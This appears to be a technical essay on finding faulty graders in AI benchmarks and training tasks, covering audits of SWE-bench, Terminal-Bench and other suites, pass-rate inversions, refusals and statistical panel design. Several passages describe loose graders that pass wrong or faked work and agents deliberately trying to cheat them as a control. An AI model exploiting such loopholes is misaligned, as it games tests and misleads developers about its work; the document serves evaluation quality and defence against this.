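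Reading grading code seems to produce far more suspected faults than confirmed ones. For Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include data processing and statistics, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code, and it reported 723 possible faults. A second model tried to refute each one and could not refute 158 of them. The researchers could turn 70 of those into test attempts, of which 36 confirmed the fault and 2 refuted it. The other 32 were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution did not score full marks in the researchers' setup.

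Some of the confirmed faults were serious. In one task, the program has to assign transactions to customers, but the grader compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader searches the code of a survival analysis for five text patterns but never runs it, so it passes a script that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

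Correlation tests are poorly suited to finding faults that many tasks share. The MCP-Atlas tasks all use one judge model, so its errors affect the whole benchmark. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40. Yin and colleagues found another shared fault while checking 267 tasks from several benchmarks. The program that reads Terminal-Bench's test results counted skipped tests as passes, which led to false accepts on 35 of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks in their collection.

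Most of these official graders erred by accepting wrong attempts, whereas graders written by language models tend to err by rejecting correct ones. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write graders for their 222 tasks, and these graders accepted between 21% and 70% of correct attempts while rejecting between 79% and 96% of wrong ones. Such graders would look excellent to a developer who tested them only with wrong attempts. On tasks judged by the final state of a system, GPT-5.6-sol's graders accepted none of the attempts designed to fool them, but also accepted only 23% of the correct ones.

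Much of this damage is easy to find. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejects came from graders that rejected every attempt at their task. A panel of reference models would have a pass rate of zero on such a task, as it would on a very hard one. Running the reference solution through the grader once is enough to distinguish the two cases, because a working grader would accept it.

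### Faults that pass the controls

SWE-bench tasks come with tests that fail on the original code and pass after the original programmer's repair. Every task has therefore already passed the reference and empty controls, but OpenAI still judged 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited to be faulty. In the task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the reference solution passes because it defines that function. An empty submission fails, and so would most nearly correct submissions. The fault appears only when someone submits a correct repair with a different function name.

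Yin and colleagues saw the same problem when models tested their own graders. One model's grader for a Django task rejected valid fixes if they edited `__init__.py`. The model tested the grader on a valid fix that edited only `query.py`, so the test passed and the restriction went unnoticed. A task author who writes both the reference solution and the tests can make the same mistake, because both contain the same assumptions.

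Finding such faults requires comparing the grader with the task description. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models for this. For each task, a model reads the description, reference solution, grading script and setup, and reports any inconsistencies. The method needs no attempts by other models. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 faults that several rounds of human review had missed and that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one, the description named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the description specified chemical structures, but the grader checked for drug names.

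A separate test used 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%) for under $15. That figure doesn't measure how many of the models' reports were right. Tu and colleagues present the reports as material for an expert to check, and the audit of Agents' Last Exam supports that caution, since many of the suspicions in it were refuted.

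### How OpenAI chose which tasks to inspect

OpenAI relied on experienced engineers in both of its audits of coding benchmarks, but it selected the tasks for them differently. For SWE-bench Verified, it selected tasks by pass rate, giving the engineers only the 138 that o3 had not solved consistently. For SWE-Bench Pro, it used an automated filter that read each task's description, its tests and the models' attempts, and it mentions no pass-rate threshold. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. From two reviews of those 286, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken.

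In one review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review confirmed 70% of the flagged tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. Their review confirmed 87%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

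How tasks were selected seems to have affected which faults the engineers found. Among the faulty tasks in the SWE-bench Verified audit, about 91% had tests that required something the description did not. Such tests lower pass rates, so a search among failures should find them. In SWE-Bench Pro, tests that checked too little were the main problem in about 28% of the tasks the engineers called broken. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but a search among failures is bound to miss many graders that accept too much.

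The scores on SWE-Bench Pro lead to a similar conclusion. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If all 249 tasks the engineers marked are broken, a model that passed every other task and none of these would score 66%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least 42% of the broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from loose tests, and others may have come from memorized details of the original fix. Either way, a developer who inspected only the tasks such a model failed would have missed at least 105 broken ones.

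### Using profiles to decide what to check

Supporters of pass-rate methods can accept most of this evidence. Hardy and colleagues, for example, offer their correlation score only for ordering a review queue. On this view, developers use a pass-rate profile to decide where to look, then use controls and inspection to establish what is wrong.

The audits provide some support for this division of work. OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it had selected by pass rate. It did not review a comparison group, but Aggarwal and Hu's two judge models found overly strict tests in 23% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found tests that went beyond the description in 54% of the tasks they reviewed. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different standards, but it suggests that repeated failure roughly doubled the chance of finding this kind of fault. The Terminal-Bench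 3 audit also selected tasks by pass rate, checking only those that every ordinary attempt had failed.

A panel also supplies attempts that no task author would think of. Overly strict tests pass the usual controls because the reference solution satisfies them, but a dozen models may solve the problem in several valid ways, some of which the tests may reject. OpenAI's filter used such attempts, and they helped Tu and colleagues a little. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench when it could read an agent's program and results as well as the task files, and 10 when it could read only the task files.

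Real attempts also show whether a fault matters in practice. The tests for more than a third of the DeepSWE tasks accepted an incomplete solution that Zhang and colleagues had constructed, yet Rajan's checks confirmed only 0.9% of leading models' passing DeepSWE solutions as wrong. Models working on a feature may rarely leave out the block that the tests fail to check. The rate among real solutions is probably more useful for a benchmark, but the result from constructed solutions deserves more weight in training, because the model being trained may produce attempts that no reference model made.

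The remaining disagreement is about tasks with ordinary pass rates. A developer who runs controls only on tasks with strange pass rates will usually miss a hackable grader on a task with a pass rate of 41%. The reference and empty controls don't need a model, so there is little reason to limit them to certain tasks. Expert review is scarcer, so pass rates can help decide which tasks to review first, provided that reviewers also examine some tasks picked at random. Before Terminal-Bench accepts a task, its maintainers run a leading agent, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat, and experts in the field compare the task description with the grader.

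It is still unknown how much a profile adds once the controls have run. The Terminal-Bench 3 records could help answer this because they contain both ordinary trials and controls. Researchers would have to extend the checks from the 125 unsolved tasks to those that some models passed, then see whether tasks with unusual profiles were more likely to have faulty graders than the rest.

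## When a weaker model wins for honest reasons

A weaker model can beat a stronger one on a task even when the grader is sound. "Stronger" usually means only that a model passed more tasks in total, and such a model may still be poor at a particular skill, refuse a particular request or run out of time. The weaker model's win then reflects a real difference between the models, and a developer who blames the grader will waste time reviewing it or discard a good task.

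### Two abilities and one ranking

Truong and colleagues extend their argument about correlations to tasks that draw on several abilities. Each model has a list of abilities θ, and each task j has a list of weights λⱼ that says how much each ability helps. The chance of a pass is

P = σ(λⱼᵀθ − zⱼ)

where λⱼᵀθ is the weighted sum of the model's abilities and zⱼ is the task's difficulty. Under local independence, the covariance of two tasks across the panel is approximately

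Cov(j, k) ≈ gⱼ gₖ λⱼᵀΣλₖ

Here gⱼ and gₖ are the slopes of the two probability curves at the panel's average ability, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the abilities across the panel. Because both slopes are positive, the covariance of the two tasks has the same sign as λⱼᵀΣλₖ.

Suppose a panel has two models, one strong in mathematics and weak in Thai, the other the reverse. The mathematics task uses only mathematical ability, so its weights are (1, 0), and the Thai task has weights (0, 1). Both tasks have a difficulty of 0.

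| Model | Mathematics ability | Thai ability | Passes the mathematics task | Passes the Thai task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 88% | 27% |
| B | −1 | 2 | 27% | 88% |

With these weights, λⱼᵀΣλₖ is the covariance between the two abilities, −2.25, so the tasks correlate negatively even though both graders are sound. If the developer's set contains nine such mathematics tasks and one Thai task, model A should pass about 8.2 of the ten and model B about 3.3. Model A therefore ranks as the stronger model, so the Thai task shows an inversion of 61 points.

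If the weights are never negative and the abilities correlate positively across the panel, the covariance stays positive. In a large, varied panel, models that are good at mathematics are probably better than average at Thai too, so a correlation test may not flag a problem. But even if the two abilities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, about one random pair of models in five ranks in opposite orders on them. This matters more for a developer with two or three reference models than for one with eighty.

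Weights can also be negative, in which case a weaker model can win even if the abilities are not opposed. WMDP is a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which a model passes by refusing or by not knowing the answer. Ai2 found a correlation of −0.89 between WMDP scores and general reasoning. If WMDP questions were mixed into a batch of reasoning tasks, many would look inverted even though the grader works as intended.

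### Tasks that larger models do worse on

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted a dataset with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. In one task, hindsight neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt begins with examples whose answers are correct but misleading, then presents a bet whose outcome conflicts with its expected value. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models started around chance and fell below it at about 10²² computing operations of training. The larger models were more confident in a tempting wrong answer, and the grader correctly failed them.

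*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven tasks from the contest, accuracy declined but then recovered once the models were large enough. With a single worked example in the prompt, accuracy on all the tasks either fell and then recovered or stayed flat as model size increased. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and found that accuracy mostly held steady or rose as the models reasoned for longer. That experiment varied the length of reasoning rather than model size, so it does not show that the size effect has gone.

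*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found new cases by comparing larger and smaller versions of newer open models that answer questions about images. The larger version led in 74.8% of comparisons but lost on some tests of perception. The researchers reran 375 of the comparisons it had lost, asking both models to reason step by step. The larger version then led in 101 and still clearly trailed in 96.

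Confident mistakes may also explain why inversions are so common on hard multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues had six models answer each question 20 times and flagged questions on which the pass rate fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain. On GPQA, they flagged between 48% and 58% of questions, depending on the panel. It is very unlikely that half of GPQA's answer keys are wrong, since Land and Bikel's much larger and stronger panel showed few inversions on GPQA Diamond. More likely, weak models guessed while better ones agreed on a wrong option, as in those few inversions. Some flagged questions were flawed, though. When Hu and colleagues inspected examples from their six benchmarks, they found duplicate options and wrong reference answers.

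To distinguish a task that misleads strong models from a faulty grader, a developer can change the prompt and leave the grader alone. If adding a worked example or asking for step-by-step reasoning puts the stronger models back ahead, they were probably approaching the task badly. A grader with a wrong answer in its key would still reject the correct answer under the new prompt.

Changing answer length is a less reliable check. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. According to the paper's title, limits on length reverse that order. Long answers may lead large models into error, but they may also cause a grader that takes the last number in a response, as GSM8K's does, to extract the wrong number. The developer has to read some of the rejected long answers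 to find out which happened. The 24.6-point gap also overstates the effect for a typical problem, because the paper reports it only for problems where small models did better.

### Refusals and requests for clarification

A model that refuses a task fails it, however capable the model is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

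Refusals could also make a weaker model outscore a stronger one on a sound security task. Suppose the task is to break into a test server. A capable model with strict safety training declines, and a weaker model with looser training does as asked. In a mixed panel, the stricter models may often be the stronger ones. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, which include leading commercial systems, had a mean HarmBench score of 0.776, against 0.507 for open-weight models.

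Refusals are easy to check for because they appear in the transcripts. The developer can exclude them and recalculate each model's pass rate over the remaining attempts. If the stronger model now leads, refusals caused the inversion. If it still trails, the developer should examine the grader.

Asking for clarification can have a similar effect. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the descriptions of long tasks and measures how agents do with and without a tool for asking the user questions. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that agents passed in at least one of three attempts.

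| Model | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% |

A developer who ranked the two models by their results with the tool would see the ranking reverse without the tool. The grader is sound in both settings, but the environment is flawed because the description omits something the model needs. The reversal is a useful warning even though it wrongly suggests a problem with the grader.

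The most direct check is to add the missing detail to the description and run both models again. Letting the models ask questions instead has less predictable effects. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), allowing up to three or ten questions changed pass rates by −12.3 to +8.6 percentage points. The largest fall was only ten tasks out of about 81, so some of this variation may be chance.

### Agent software and time limits

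A model that edits files or operates a website works through agent software, which gives it tools, returns their results and determines when the run ends. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats each combination of model and software as a separate test-taker, because the software's search strategy, use of tools and recovery from errors contribute substantially to the score. If a weak model has a browser tool that handles pop-up windows and a strong model does not, the weak model may win on every website with pop-ups.

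*Messier* reduces this problem by keeping, for each model and benchmark, the agent software with the highest score. This removes many poor matches between model and software, but it won't help if the highest-scoring software has a tool that fails on one kind of task. When a task looks inverted, the developer can run the weak and strong models in the same software and search the logs for tool errors.

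Time limits can invert a profile too, although there seems to be little published evidence on how often they do. A strong model might solve 80% of its attempts given enough time, but need more than half an hour for three quarters of those solutions. With a half-hour limit it would pass 20%, while a weaker model that always finishes in time might pass 30%. The grader correctly fails unfinished work. Doubling the limit on a few inverted tasks would reveal this cause, because the strong model's pass rate should rise sharply while the weak model's hardly changes. Whether the task needs fixing depends on whether the developer wanted to train speed too.

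### Memorized answers

A weaker model can pass a task because it saw the solution in training, while a stronger model has to work out the answer. Such memorization is one possible explanation for why the 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with wrong labels.

The copyright questions in HarmBench show the opposite effect. They ask for protected text, such as song lyrics, and a model passes if it does not reproduce the text. Stewart and colleagues argue that the result depends mostly on what a model memorized, rather than on whether it judges the request harmful. A model that never learned the lyrics can pass without any inclination to refuse. When the researchers estimated a separate ability for each kind of question, the abilities for direct requests and for requests inside a longer scenario correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603.

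On an ordinary task, the developer can test for memorization by changing details that affect the answer, such as the numbers in a problem or a program's required behavior. The developer should update the reference solution and expected results to match, but leave the grading logic unchanged. A model that relied on memory should then lose its advantage. If the weaker model still wins, memorization of the original answer probably doesn't explain the result, and a fault in the grading logic becomes more likely.

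### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Honest inversions should be rare if a single ability explains nearly all the differences between models. A single ability might explain this much because language models share a basic training objective, predicting the next piece of internet text. Hardy and colleagues hypothesize that this objective dominates performance across very different benchmarks, even after later training. Human abilities may be more varied because people do not all learn in the same way.

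Some measurements support treating ability as a single scale. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. One general factor dominated the results. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of responses, and once the general factor was removed, two questions from the same subject were hardly more alike than two from different subjects. Item response theory also does not strictly require a single ability. One dominant factor is enough, according to a convention cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

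When benchmarks also test what models are willing to do, results can depend on more than reasoning ability. Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without labeling the benchmarks by purpose. Ai2 found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, and both appeared again when it repeated the analysis. BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass an unseen question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's average on that benchmark. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 warns that a different selection could reveal different abilities. None of the models was newer than March 2025.

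Safety behaves more like several abilities than one. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01.

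The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks are graded. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks that define contextual harm, are also the only two of the eight graded by matching text. If some models phrase their refusals in ways the matching program misses, they would score low on both, and the grading fault would look like an ability that both benchmarks measure. The published results cannot rule this out.

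Hardy and colleagues' hypothesis is compatible with the safety results. The evidence for one dominant ability comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, where models answer as well as they can, while the clearest evidence for several abilities comes from refusals and withheld knowledge. Coding and office tasks are more like the knowledge and reasoning tests, so a single ranking is a reasonable starting point for them if the developer separates out refusals.

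Even on knowledge tests, a single ranking is reliable only for models whose scores are well apart. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, analyzed five tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, each with results from at least 1,800 models. They needed 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark, to best predict the models' responses. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions that least favored any family, such as Llama or Qwen. Only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point, 31–47% reversed on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11–25% for random sets of questions of the same size. An inversion between two such models is weak evidence of a flaw in the grader, since a different choice of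 questions could have reversed their ranking.

### Calibrating within one kind of task

The usual remedy for honest inversions is to estimate each model's ability separately for each kind of task. In the example with models A and B, the developer would compare Thai tasks only with other Thai tasks. Model B would rank as stronger on those tasks, so the inversion would disappear.

Stewart and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well this works. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench questions. For each question, they tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse had different pass rates. Thirteen questions showed a difference when they matched models on one overall score, but only 1 did when they matched them on separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and copyright questions. A second statistical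 test showed a similar drop, from 17 to 2.

This does not prove that 12 of the 13 alarms were false. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate scores are estimated from the same questions they are used to check, so they can absorb real differences between developers. They can also absorb a grader's fault. Suppose all of a supplier's spreadsheet tasks use a grader that rejects the file format the strongest model prefers. Compared with the other tasks, every spreadsheet task looks inverted. If the models are scored on spreadsheets alone, the strongest model appears to be bad at spreadsheets, and no task stands out even though the grader is still faulty.

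When several abilities are fitted at once, repeated runs of the fitting procedure can also disagree. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted statistical models with two and three abilities to 15 small benchmarks. R̂, which measures agreement between runs, should be very close to 1, but only 2 of the 30 fits had a value below 1.05. Separate one-ability fits are simpler, and *Messier* uses them for five groups of agent tasks: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces and function calling. It requires at least 20 models in each group, which is more than many developers will have.

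Another option is to compare models within one family, since they share much of their training. Exams pose a similar problem when students have had different teachers. *Identifying Unfair Items in Educational Measurement* (Bakman, 2012) describes a question that looked unfair for one lecturer's students but not for those of two others, because it used a term that some students had not met. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 28.1% of GSM8K questions broke the expected order in a panel of models from several developers, but only 3.8% did among six Qwen2.5 models. On GPQA the change was much smaller, from 57.6% to 48.2%. Using one family seems to remove alarms caused by differences in training, but not those caused by confident mistakes. It may also hide real faults, because models in a family can share the habits that a bad grader rewards. When Truong and colleagues added models from more developers,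 more of the questions they flagged were faulty.

Calibration within one kind of task therefore removes mainly the false alarms that come from mixing tasks that need different abilities. Traps for strong models, time limits and memorized answers can still invert a single task within its group, so that a weaker model outscores a stronger one. A developer can compare pass rates both within each group and across all tasks. If a task looks inverted within its own group and the models are far apart in strength, the developer should review it first. If a whole group looks inverted only against the other tasks, the developer should test its grader with controls before concluding that the strong models lack the skill.

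## How many models, attempts and reviews a reliable flag takes

The correlation tests and fitted curves described earlier mostly come from studies with 40 to 114 models. A developer checking a batch of environments may have only six or so reference models, and each attempt costs money. Whether the methods still work with so few models depends on how often chance alone produces a suspicious profile, how much each extra model adds, and how many of the tasks are faulty. The calculations of chance, base rates and cost below are original unless a source is named.

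### Inversions that arise by chance

Suppose a strong model's true pass rate on a sound task is 60% and a weak model's is 40%. If each makes eight attempts, the weak model scores higher on about 14% of such tasks, and the two tie on another 14%. The table shows how often the weak model scores higher for other pass rates and numbers of attempts.

| True pass rates (weak, strong) | 4 attempts each | 8 attempts each | 16 attempts each | 64 attempts each |
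|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% | 17% | 14% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 30%, 70% | 6% | 2.6% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 20%, 80% | 1.0% | 0.15% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |

Models with pass rates further apart need far fewer attempts. With pass rates of 20% and 80%, four attempts per model give about as few chance inversions, in which the weaker model outscores the stronger one, as 64 attempts per model with pass rates of 40% and 60%.

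In practice a developer does not know the true pass rates, and on some sound tasks the two models are equally good. A safer rule flags a task only if the weak model leads by a set margin. With eight attempts per model and a required lead of four passes, the rule flags at most 3.8% of sound tasks by chance, and the rate is that high only when both models pass half the time. If the grader is fully reversed and the weak model passes 80% of the time and the strong one 20%, the rule flags the task about 80% of the time.

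The rule almost never catches a mild inversion. In the earlier example, where the grader was strict mainly on the strong model, the pass rates were 18% and 12%, and the rule would flag that task less than 2% of the time. A developer would need about 440 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small with a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Why attempts cannot replace models

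More attempts give a more precise estimate of a model's pass rate on a task, but they don't show whether the model is typical of others of its strength. If a weak model has memorized the answer, a thousand attempts will only confirm that it passes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about fitted curves. Repeated attempts by one model at the same question reduce noise but add no independent test-takers, so estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

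Six models therefore provide limited evidence, no matter how many times each one attempts a task. If success on some kind of task had nothing to do with general strength, all three weaker models would outscore all three stronger ones by chance on one such task in 20, even with perfectly measured pass rates. With four models on each side, this would happen on one task in 70.

Correlations are also unreliable when there are few models. If a sound task has a true correlation of 0.5 with the models' scores on other tasks, a standard approximation puts the chance of measuring a negative correlation at about 17% with six models, 3% with 15, and practically zero with 72. Choosing models that are far apart in strength raises the true correlation, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

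*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which compared fits from panels of 50 to 140 models, describes two ways that curve fitting can fail outright. If almost every model fails a question, the question's estimated difficulty goes towards infinity. If every model of above-average ability passes and every other model fails, the estimated discrimination also goes towards infinity. With only six models, such a perfect split is an ordinary result on a sound task.

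### What researchers have tested

Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, including large models, with new releases added every quarter. They based this on an experiment with GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, in which they drew random panels of different sizes and used each panel's results to select the 50 most suspicious questions. With larger panels, they found more faulty questions, and the results varied less between draws.

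The evidence for the ten organizations is weaker. Truong and colleagues drew between 1 and 18 organizations at random and included all of their models, so panels with more organizations usually had more models too. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from diversity and how much from size.

Hardy and colleagues tested the signed isotonic R² on samples of 50 models and 200 questions, and also in 5,600 resamples with between 8 and 512 questions. The smallest panels in those resamples were still 40% of the original size, or roughly 30 models. The results support using the score on a short list of tasks, but provide little evidence about how it performs with a panel of six models.

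Land and Bikel tested panels of seven models and found that a simple count of failures worked better than the fitted curves. But the models in those panels still ranged from weak to strong, and Land and Bikel warn that a panel dominated by one model family may do worse.

Multiple-choice questions allow smaller panels because each response can carry more information than a pass or a fail. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that each of 189 models gave to every answer option. Their method needed as few as five models to produce useful estimates for questions, while pass/fail methods became unstable with small panels. They tested how well the estimates predicted other models' answers, but not whether the estimates exposed faulty questions. The method also needs a fixed set of options, which tasks such as program repair lack.

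### Related models count for less than their number

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so ten models that agree are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Studies of judge models measure this with an effective number of votes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as n judges if ρ is 0 and as one judge if ρ is 1.

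*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation (ρ) of 0.391 between judges, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth about two independent votes, as measured by their right-or-wrong errors.

Mixing model families may help a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judge models to check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, six judges from one family would be worth 1.6 votes, and six from different families 2.2. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between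 same-family pairs and other pairs. Their errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for reference panels. Judges' errors correlate partly because some questions are hard for everyone, and comparing weak and strong models on the same task largely cancels that shared difficulty. Behavior shared by the models at one end of the panel is a more serious danger. If the three strongest models come from one developer and all refuse the same request, the profile inverts as if three independent models had failed.

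In a large panel, removing any one developer's models seems to change the results little. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tested this with 122 models from 17 developers on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It removed one developer at a time and recalculated every question's correlation with the rest score. On average, the new values correlated at 0.997 with the original ones. Even without OpenAI's 21 models, the correlation was 0.988.

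That result concerns how the questions compare with one another, and the estimates for individual questions were less certain. When the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models at random, the 90% interval for a question's correlation was about 0.23 wide on average. The researchers also warn that stable estimates do not show that the models are independent. A panel of six models is less protected, since removing one developer's models could remove a third of the panel.

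### Whether the order of strength is known

An inversion is informative only if the developer knows which model is stronger. For leading models, the developer often cannot tell this from public leaderboards. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the task-by-task results of 254 submissions to SWE-bench leaderboards. It compared neighboring entries with a McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that one entry passed and the other failed.

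Among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the test could not separate any of the 29 neighboring pairs. The median difference in score was one task out of 500, but the median pair disagreed on 61 tasks, so in a typical pair the lower-ranked entry passed about 30 tasks that the higher-ranked one failed. A developer who treated each of these as an inversion would flag 6% of the benchmark, mostly because of chance or small differences in skill. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use, a pair that disagrees on 61 tasks needs a gap of about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, for its ranking to be meaningful.

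The ranking of systems is clearer when their scores are further apart. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, the 24 entries scored between 0.2% and 52.6%. The same statistical test separated 14 of the 23 neighboring pairs. The larger number of tasks and the wider range of scores both help explain the difference.

Agent software also affects how reference models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 Verified tasks depending on the software around it, a difference of 29.8 percentage points, while the top 30 leaderboard entries spanned only 8.8 points. Some software scored higher than an alternative with one model and lower with another, so a developer cannot correct for software by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, and teams may have tuned their software to particular models. Even so, a developer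 should measure the strength of reference models in the same software that will run the new tasks, rather than copy their order from a leaderboard.

### Most flags may be false

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks in a batch have faulty graders. A test that catches 60% of the faulty tasks flags 30 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 950 sound tasks, that adds about 48 false flags. Only 30 of the roughly 78 flagged tasks, or 39%, are faulty, and the test misses the other 20 faulty tasks.

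The result depends heavily on the share of faulty tasks in the batch:

| Faulty tasks per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 84% |

If a batch has as many faulty tasks as OpenAI estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, it would fall in the last row. A batch that has already passed careful checks may be closer to the first row, where the same test would be much less precise. Precision measured on an old benchmark carries over to a new batch only if the two have similar shares of faulty tasks.

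Precision figures from small reviews are also uncertain. The best result from Truong and colleagues, 42 confirmed faults in 50 questions, is compatible with a true precision between about 71% and 92%. It was also the highest of nine results, so luck probably accounts for part of it.

More attempts reduce the false flags caused by chance, but not those caused by sound tasks on which weaker models truly do better. If 3% of sound tasks are like this, for instance because stronger models refuse them, about 28 false flags would remain in the batch with 50 faulty tasks even if pass rates were measured perfectly. The assumed catch rate of 60% is also optimistic, because lenient graders rarely cause weaker models to outscore stronger ones.

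### What the attempts cost

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* reports a logged agent cost of $105,933 for 25,887 trials, including those in which an agent tried to cheat, or about $4 per trial. As a rough estimate for long tasks, eight attempts by each of six models would therefore cost about $200 per task. The 440 attempts from each of two models needed to detect the mild inversion would cost about $3,600.

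Costs vary widely around the average. On tasks that agents rarely passed, the cheapest successful attempt typically produced about 25,000 tokens of output, compared with 12,000 on easier tasks. Small reference models usually cost less than leading ones, and a short mathematics question costs far less than an hour of command-line work.

A cost of $200 per task is affordable compared with the $200 to $2,000 it costs to build a task, or the $2,400 that Mechanize estimates for training on it. It is harder to justify if the only goal is to find faulty graders. For the batch with 50 faulty tasks, the attempts would cost about $196,000, or $6,500 for each fault found. Reviewers would open 2.6 flagged tasks per fault, compared with 20 if they picked tasks at random, so the panel saves money only if a review costs more than about $375.

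Many developers already run models on new tasks to check that they are the right difficulty for training. If those runs include both weak and strong models, pass-rate profiles take almost no extra compute.

A developer who pays for every attempt can screen in two stages. The first stage runs two models of widely different ability, with four attempts each, and costs about $33 per task. If the weaker model passes more attempts, the developer runs the full panel. The first stage catches about 94% of graders that reverse true pass rates of 20% and 80%. It also sends to the full panel 1% of sound tasks with those rates, and 36% of sound tasks on which both models pass half the time.

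### A procedure for a small panel

With six models, the following procedure limits flags that arise by chance and uses reviewers' time well. No published study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose three weak and three strong models.** Run them in the same agent software on about 100 tasks with trusted graders. Every strong model should beat every weak one by at least 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues put the smallest difference that 100 tasks can reliably detect at roughly 17 points. The weak models should still pass some tasks, because a model that always fails cannot produce an inversion. Each group should include more than one developer.

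2. **Set the rule and its error rate before running the new tasks.** With eight attempts per model, each group makes 24 attempts. Flag a task if the weak group has at least seven more passes than the strong group. Chance then flags at most 3% of the tasks on which the strong group is truly at least as good. If the grader passes the weak group 60% of the time and the strong group 30%, the rule has about a 58% chance of catching it.

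3. **List unanimous results separately.** The rule cannot flag a task that every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Those tasks need an outside estimate of difficulty or a direct check of the grader.

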